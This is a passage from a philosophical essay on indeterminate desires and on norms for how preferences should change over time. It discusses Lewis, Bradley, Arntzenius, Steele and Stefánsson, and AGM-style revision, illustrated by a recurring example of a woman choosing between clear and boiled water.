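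Indeterminacy is different from uncertainty. If Ana had wanted one of the two things and we did not know which, it would make sense to give each a probability and average the results. De Blanc's procedure gave infected water a value of 0.5 in one version of the case, the same value an observer who thought the two equally likely would get. If her desire was indeterminate, there is no fact about which one she wanted, so the probabilities have nothing to describe, and an even split would be an extra decision about how much each property should count. Physicists could keep both quantities and give them different names. Ana can also separate her two desires, but if she has only infected clear water and boiled cloudy water, she still has to choose which to drink.

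Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, gives a more optimistic account of conceptual change, in which scientists gradually come to understand what they have been talking about. He allows that a term can have several ways of referring, which he calls its reference potential, so it may refer to different things on different occasions. If Ana's desires work like this, she may have wanted safety when she warned her child away from a pond, and a clear look when she poured a guest's drink. Each desire was definite, and it would be a mistake to look for a single desire behind both.

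### Whether later choices can fix an earlier desire

If Ana takes the boiled water, it is natural to conclude that she had wanted safety all along. On the theory Elliott describes, the content of an agent's state depends partly on the states that would follow it given various kinds of evidence, including evidence the agent never receives. Ana was already disposed to choose the boiled water if she learned about microbes, and this disposition helped fix what she wanted. She would therefore have had the same desire if the doctor had never come. Her later choice is evidence of the disposition and need not determine what she wanted earlier.

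The inference is weaker if the doctor changed Ana's desires as well as her beliefs. In Lewis's simplified model, basic desires never change, so every change in behaviour must come from new evidence. According to Elliott, Lewis acknowledged this as one of the model's serious oversimplifications. A frightening talk about cholera might give Ana a new desire for safety. To rule this out, the interpreter needs to know how she would have responded before the talk to other evidence, such as the news about chalk.

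Ana might also choose differently depending on the order in which a doctor tells her the same truths. The order gives her no information about the water, so no constant desire makes both choices reasonable responses to evidence. An interpreter can treat one choice as a lapse if her other dispositions support this. Otherwise, the case is a reason to regard her earlier desire as indeterminate.

Lewis's later view also allows for an error that a constructivist who relies on informed choices could not recognise. If a full explanation would leave Ana craving infected water, Lewis can consider what her inner state does in other people. If that state normally leads people to avoid infected water once they know about microbes, it may be a desire to stay well in Ana too, and her craving would then be an abnormal effect of it. This works only if Ana belongs to a kind with typical members, because a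 unique agent has no others of its kind whose responses could show that its own is abnormal. In the *Postscripts*, Lewis grants that if Karl were a unique being, it would be right to ask about him alone.

### Rival interpretations and what remains to preserve

Lewis accepts that interpretation is sometimes indeterminate, when no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly and several compromises are equally good. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he doesn't believe that two different interpretations of someone's beliefs and desires could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo, and it is more a statement of faith than an argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation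 and Radical Interpretation* describes the opposite view, that there is never a single correct way to determine what people mean and believe. This view began with W. V. Quine's work on translation.

Davidson thinks this kind of indeterminacy is no more troubling than the choice between stating a weight in grams or in ounces. The comparison suits rival interpretations that differ only in how they divide the same facts between belief and meaning. It doesn't suit the two interpretations of Ana, because a friend trying to give her what she had always wanted would bring clear but infected water under one interpretation and cloudy but boiled water under the other.

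Even if both interpretations of Ana are equally good, we can still preserve whatever they agree on. On both, safe clear water is at least as good as any other kind, and infected cloudy water is no better than any other. Only 2 of the 24 strict rankings of the four kinds of water fit this, the same two that remained when Ana weighed properties separately and counted safety as a benefit. But each rival interpretation we add can reduce this agreement. If we also admit one on which she wanted clear water until the doctor's visit and infected cloudy water from then on, the interpretations agree only about her old choices, which the constructivist already had. Interpretation therefore narrows the new rankings only as far as charity, simplicity and naturalness can rule out such rivals.

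This proposal identifies errors better than most of the earlier ones, since it allows that Ana can choose wrongly because of a false belief or an abnormal response. Some of this success depends on the interpreter's view of what is reasonable to want. It is also the least practical proposal so far, because it requires all the physical facts about a person, which nobody has. Lewis says he is not interested in a practical method. Ana's friends can still ask her about the chalk, and she can ask herself, but her answer will be a prediction about what she would choose, and it may be wrong.

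## Norms of coherence for preferences that change over time

Even if Ana's friends could establish exactly what she wanted from water before the doctor explained microbes to her, they wouldn't know whether she ought to want the same thing afterwards. Some philosophers have proposed norms that connect an agent's preferences at different times. If there are such norms, someone could have sensible preferences on Monday and on Tuesday and still be irrational for changing from one set to the other.

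The plausibility of such a norm depends on what has changed. If Ana knows that sewage sometimes gets into the well and then hears that it has, she has learned something within a fixed model. If she comes to enjoy the chalky taste of cloudy water, her basic tastes have changed. If she hears of microbes for the first time, her awareness has grown. A single event, such as a frightening talk about cholera, can combine these changes.

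### What Bradley's models keep fixed

The economist Gary Becker thought we could explain behaviour in general by assuming that people maximise expected utility and that their tastes are fixed and universal. Bradley (2008) assesses this claim in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, using models that each hold less fixed than the last. In the first, only the agent's information changes. In the second, its prior beliefs can change too. The third, generalised conditioning, also allows its fundamental desires to change.

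Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, builds generalised conditioning on Jeffrey's theory. Take a set of possibilities *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Some experience changes the agent's probabilities for them, its desirabilities for them, or both. Let *p* and *v* be the agent's probabilities and desirabilities before the experience, and *q* and *w* those afterwards. For any proposition *X*,

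*q*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*X* | *A*ᵢ) · *q*(*A*ᵢ),

*w*(*X*) = Σ [*v*(*X* and *A*ᵢ) + *w*(*A*ᵢ) − *v*(*A*ᵢ)] · *q*(*A*ᵢ | *X*).

The agent keeps its *conditional* preferences fixed. In Bradley's example, a dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. The guest phones the hosts to learn which bottle to bring, but both conditional preferences stay the same.

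If only beliefs shift, Bradley proposes the simpler formula

*w*(*X*) = Σ *v*(*X* and *A*ᵢ) · *q*(*A*ᵢ | *X*) − *k*.

Here *k* is the sum of *v*(*A*ᵢ) · *q*(*A*ᵢ), on a scale where a proposition that is necessarily true has desirability 0. It measures how much better the world has turned out than the agent expected.

Suppose Ana is equally likely to draw water from the well or the stream, and thinks there is an even chance of sewage in the well, whichever she uses. A neighbour then inspects the well and convinces her that it is 90 per cent likely to be clean.

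| | If the well is clean | If it has sewage in it | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the well | 6 | −8 | −1 | 1.8 |
| Draw from the stream | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.8 |

A clean well had a desirability of (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5, and a well with sewage had (−8 + 1) / 2 = −3.5. So *k* is 0.9 × 3.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.8. Drawing from the well now has a desirability of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 − 2.8 = 1.8, and drawing from the stream has 1 − 2.8 = −1.8, so Ana switches to the well. She would still prefer the well by 5 if she were sure it was clean, and the stream by 9 if she were sure the well had sewage.

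If only desires shift, the agent keeps its probabilities. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, shows that the formula then becomes

*w*(*X*) = *v*(*X*) + Σ [*w*(*A*ᵢ) − *v*(*A*ᵢ)] · *p*(*A*ᵢ | *X*).

Suppose Ana comes to like the taste of well water, so that the desirability of drinking it rises by 2 and the desirability of drinking stream water falls by 2. If she expects a feast to serve well water with probability 0.75 and stream water otherwise, the desirability of going to the feast rises by 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.

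These formulas constrain an agent only once we specify which possibilities its experience affected. This is because, according to a result of Bradley's that Grüne-Yanoff reports, *any* change in an agent's probabilities and desirabilities counts as generalised conditioning on some set of possibilities. Bradley also doubts that conditional attitudes should always stay fixed. Someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by stepping on it may change many other attitudes at once. He therefore suggests reading his theorem as a description of when the rule applies, not as a proof that everyone should follow it.

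The rule doesn't apply to Ana's discovery of microbes because it needs her old desirability for drinking clear water that contains them, and she had none. De Canson's refinement view doesn't supply this number, because the desirability of an old possibility doesn't determine the desirabilities of its parts. Steele and Stefánsson go further in their paper on growing awareness, arguing that a discovery replaces the agent's whole space of possibilities and changes how it understands even the old propositions. If they are right, there is no clear line between the attitudes that the discovery affected and those it left alone, so it is unclear what a conservative change would keep.

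### Ana's two coins

A different way to criticise a change of preference is to show that it costs the agent money for nothing. Ana holds a jar of cloudy water that is safe to drink. A seller offers her a jar of clear water, which he knows is contaminated, and she pays 1 coin to swap. The doctor then tells her about microbes, and she pays the seller another coin to swap back. She now has her first jar and 2 coins fewer. One could argue from this that her preferences are irrational:

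1. Before the doctor's visit, Ana preferred the clear jar to the cloudy one by more than a coin.
2. After the visit, she preferred the cloudy jar to the clear one by more than a coin.
3. An agent that prefers one jar to another by more than a coin will pay a coin to swap.
4. So Ana paid 2 coins to end up where she began, which is worse than refusing both trades by her earlier and her later preferences alike.
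5. If an agent's preferences over time lead it into such a loss, they are irrational.

The argument fails at premise 5. Ana could not foresee that her preference would change, and the seller knew something she did not. Someone who sells an umbrella on a sunny morning and buys it back for more in the afternoon rain also loses money and ends up where she began. A trader who had seen the forecast could profit from her, but we wouldn't call her irrational. If premise 5 were true, it would count against anyone who reverses a preference after learning something.

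Each of Ana's payments also made sense when she made it. Refusing both trades would have been better than making both, but she never got to choose between these two sequences while knowing what they involved. A seller who knew no more than she did could not have counted on getting the second coin. For all he knew, the doctor would tell her that the cloudiness came from something poisonous, and she would be glad she had swapped.

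The usual argument for Bayesian learning avoids this problem because it concerns *policies* for revising beliefs. As Bradley describes it, the argument purports to show that if someone commits herself to any other policy, a bookmaker who knows that policy can offer her bets that she considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. The bookmaker doesn't need to know what she will learn. Pettigrew asks in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* whether the arguments for Bayesian learning can also give us a norm for growing awareness. One obstacle in Ana's case is that she had no policy for learning about microbes and could not have stated one.

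The argument against her works only if she could foresee the reversal, the seller relied on nothing she didn't know, and she would still make the first trade. But if she could foresee the reversal, she would have a reason not to make that trade. *No Regrets, or* (Arntzenius 2007) describes a customer who gets orange juice every morning by default. Today he would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead on the day after tomorrow, but he knows that tomorrow he will pay 10 cents to switch back to juice. A merchant could apparently take 20 cents from him and still serve him juice. But because the customer foresees the switch, he can refuse to pay today. Arntzenius accepts this way out, but still finds something "deeply worrying" about such foreseeable switches in desire, as he does about cyclic preferences.

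### Deferring to a later self

Arntzenius turns this worry into a norm called Desire Reflection. The desirability of something to a person now should equal the desirability she now expects it to have for her later:

*D*(*X*, now) = expected value, now, of *D*(*X*, later).

The norm allows predictable changes in taste. Someone may prefer the taste of bananas today and know that she will prefer the taste of oranges tomorrow. But the norm forbids her from wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch.

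Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version of reflection for desire, which says that learning from evidence should not by itself produce violations. Suppose a friend starts with your beliefs and utilities, then acquires more information. He is not allowed to share it, but he can advise you how to act. Surely you should follow his advice. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend, so you should now be guided by what you expect that self to want. According to Schwarz, reflection for desire follows from the corresponding norm for belief, under the conditions that make both plausible.

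Even the weaker norm conflicts with some accounts of value. Mary can take box A alone or take both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time has put $10 in box A if it predicted that she would take A alone, and nothing otherwise. Jeffrey's theory evaluates an act by the expected value of its results given that she performs it, so taking A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. If she types in her choice, is no longer quite sure what she typed, and then looks inside the boxes, having taken both will seem better by $1 whatever she sees, and she knows this in advance. Arntzenius concludes that this way of evaluating acts is mistaken. A defender of Jeffrey could equally conclude that rationality does not require the norm.

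Desire Reflection also requires comparing the strength of desires at different times. Arntzenius notes that if desirabilities only represent preferences at a time, there may be no fact about whether a desirability today equals one tomorrow. He leaves this question open and requires only that *some* permitted choice of scales makes the equation true. One might fix the scales by assuming that each complete possible world is equally desirable at all times, but that won't help Ana, because the worlds she could describe before the doctor's visit are not the ones she can describe afterwards.

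Before the visit, Ana satisfied Desire Reflection easily because she expected no change. An agent that expects discoveries it can't describe is in a different position. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that if you predict that you will only gain awareness, your current credence in any proposition should equal your expected future credence in it, because otherwise a bookmaker can exploit you.

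Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that some discovery will lead her to give sunshine a credence of 0.4. On the supposition that this will happen, she now gives sunshine a credence of 0.6. By her own credences, the following prices are fair:

- 0.30 for a bet that pays 1 if it is sunny and her credence becomes 0.4.
- 0.30 for a bet that pays 0.60 if her credence does not become 0.4.
- 0.10 for a bet that pays 0.20 if her credence becomes 0.4.

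She pays 0.70 in total. If her credence doesn't become 0.4, she collects 0.60. If it does, she collects 0.20, and the bookmaker pays her 0.40 for a bet in which she owes him 1 if it is sunny. Whatever she then owes him cancels what she wins on the first bet. Either way, she loses 0.10. For this to work, she needs to know only how the discovery would affect her confidence in sunshine, not what she will discover.

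Merely expecting to be surprised does not expose her to this loss. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, someone assigns a credence of 0.4 to sunshine, 0.4 to cloud, and 0.2 to some kind of weather she hasn't thought of. She is sure that her credences in sunshine and cloud will become either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, and she considers the two outcomes equally likely. Her expected credence in each is still 0.4, so she satisfies the norm, even though she is certain to violate reverse Bayesianism.

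Steele and Stefánsson propose a similar norm for preferences. If you predict that the only change in you will be greater awareness, you should not predict that you will rank two actions differently than you do now. They admit that the betting argument does not apply to preferences. But they think it is irrational to pay to stop your more aware self from acting on its preferences, as someone who violates this norm would. They contrast this person with an exhausted parent of toddlers who has a vasectomy so that he can't later give in to a wish for another child. It may be reasonable for him to bind himself, because he now remembers vividly what small children are like and later he won't.

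If Ana suspected that clear water had some hidden fault, and predicted that she would prefer the cloudy jar once she understood it, then under this norm she should not prefer the clear jar now, and paying the first coin would be a mistake. If she suspected only that she had something to learn about water, and had no idea which jar she would prefer afterwards, she could pay the coin without violating the norm.

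The norm doesn't apply to experiences that also change a person's fundamental values. Steele and Stefánsson give hallucinogenic drugs as a possible example. So before Ana can apply the norm to the doctor's visit, she has to predict whether the visit will change her fundamental values or only what she can think about.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew tries to answer Edna Ullmann-Margalit's worry about decisions that change the person who makes them. He proposes evaluating options by a weighted average of the utilities of one's past, present and future selves. This gives earlier preferences some authority but not complete control, and it requires a common scale for the different selves' utilities. Suppose Ana's earlier self assigns a utility of 1 to the clear jar and 0.7 to the cloudy jar, while her later self assigns them 0 and 1. With equal weights, the cloudy jar wins by 0.85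 to 0.5. If we multiply the earlier utilities by ten, they still represent the same preferences, but the clear jar now wins by 5 to 4. A constructivist has no basis for choosing between these scales. The example also assumes that Ana's earlier self had a utility for infected clear water, and she may not have had one.

### Changing as little as possible

Other norms require the later self to respect the earlier one. They follow AGM, a theory of belief revision named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, in which someone who accepts new information gives up no more of her old beliefs than she must.

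Grüne-Yanoff gives the example of a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After sampling the menus again, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. Three strict rankings include her new preference:

| New ranking | Old comparisons reversed |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 of 3 |
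| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 of 3 |

Bradley's formula permits all three, because it applies only after the diner has assigned new desirabilities to the restaurants. Minimal change rules out the last one. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, choose between the other two by ranking the old comparisons by importance. If the diner's preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi is more important than her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese, she keeps the first and ends up with Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. If the two are equally important, she gives up both and keeps only the new preference. Haret and Wallner prove that any revision method that meets their postulates works as if it followed such a ranking. They say they aim to make the choice coherent, not to determine which choice is right.

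Grüne-Yanoff offers three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Revising them takes effort, especially when they come from appetite or addiction. Old preferences can preserve the results of reasoning that we have since forgotten. And stable preferences help people make long-term plans and remain recognisably themselves.

However, a minimal change can preserve a preference after the reason for it has gone. Ana used to rank clear water first, cloudy water second and foul water last. The doctor convinces her to prefer her cloudy jar to the contaminated clear one. The smallest change to her ranking swaps those two and leaves the contaminated jar above foul water. If the contaminated water and the foul water would make her equally ill, and she only ever cared about her health, she has no reason to prefer either.

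Grüne-Yanoff allows for such cases, since his principle protects an old preference only until the agent has reasons against it that are at least as good as the reasons for it. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both had Pakistani chefs, for example, the diner's change of mind about one could be a good reason to change her mind about the other. So we can't apply the principle without knowing the agent's reasons, and the two rankings alone don't contain them.

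### Which preferences have authority

None of these norms narrows Ana's options much after the doctor's visit. Generalised conditioning excludes none of the 24 strict rankings of the four kinds of water. The reflection norms also exclude none, because they apply to what she predicts beforehand. If all the clear water she had known was safe and all the cloudy water was infected, minimal change requires her to keep ranking safe clear water above infected cloudy water, which leaves 12 rankings.

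The norms identify an error when an agent changes its conditional preferences for no reason, ignores a reversal that it predicts, or gives up comparisons that it could have kept. But if Ana left the doctor craving infected clear water, and had not predicted this, she might have made none of these errors. The procedures are practical once someone has supplied the partition, the prediction or the ranking of comparisons. After a change of ontology, someone also has to match the old options to the new ones, since Haret and Wallner assume a fixed set of items.

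Most of these norms compare preference orders, so a constructivist can state them without mentioning utility, but has more trouble explaining why one order should have authority over the other. The reflection norms give authority to the later order because the later self knows more or can think of more. This is a good reason for Ana to listen to the person she expects to become, but it doesn't tell that person what to prefer. Minimal change gives authority to the earlier order. A constructivist can accept Grüne-Yanoff's reasons for that, but they are weak in Ana's case because any reasoning stored in her old preferences left out microbes.

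A realist has an easier answer if Ana still has the desire that produced her old preferences. If she wanted to stay well and still does, she should choose the boiled water, but her reason is her present desire to stay well. If the talk had removed that desire, the realist would also have to explain why she should act on a desire she no longer has.
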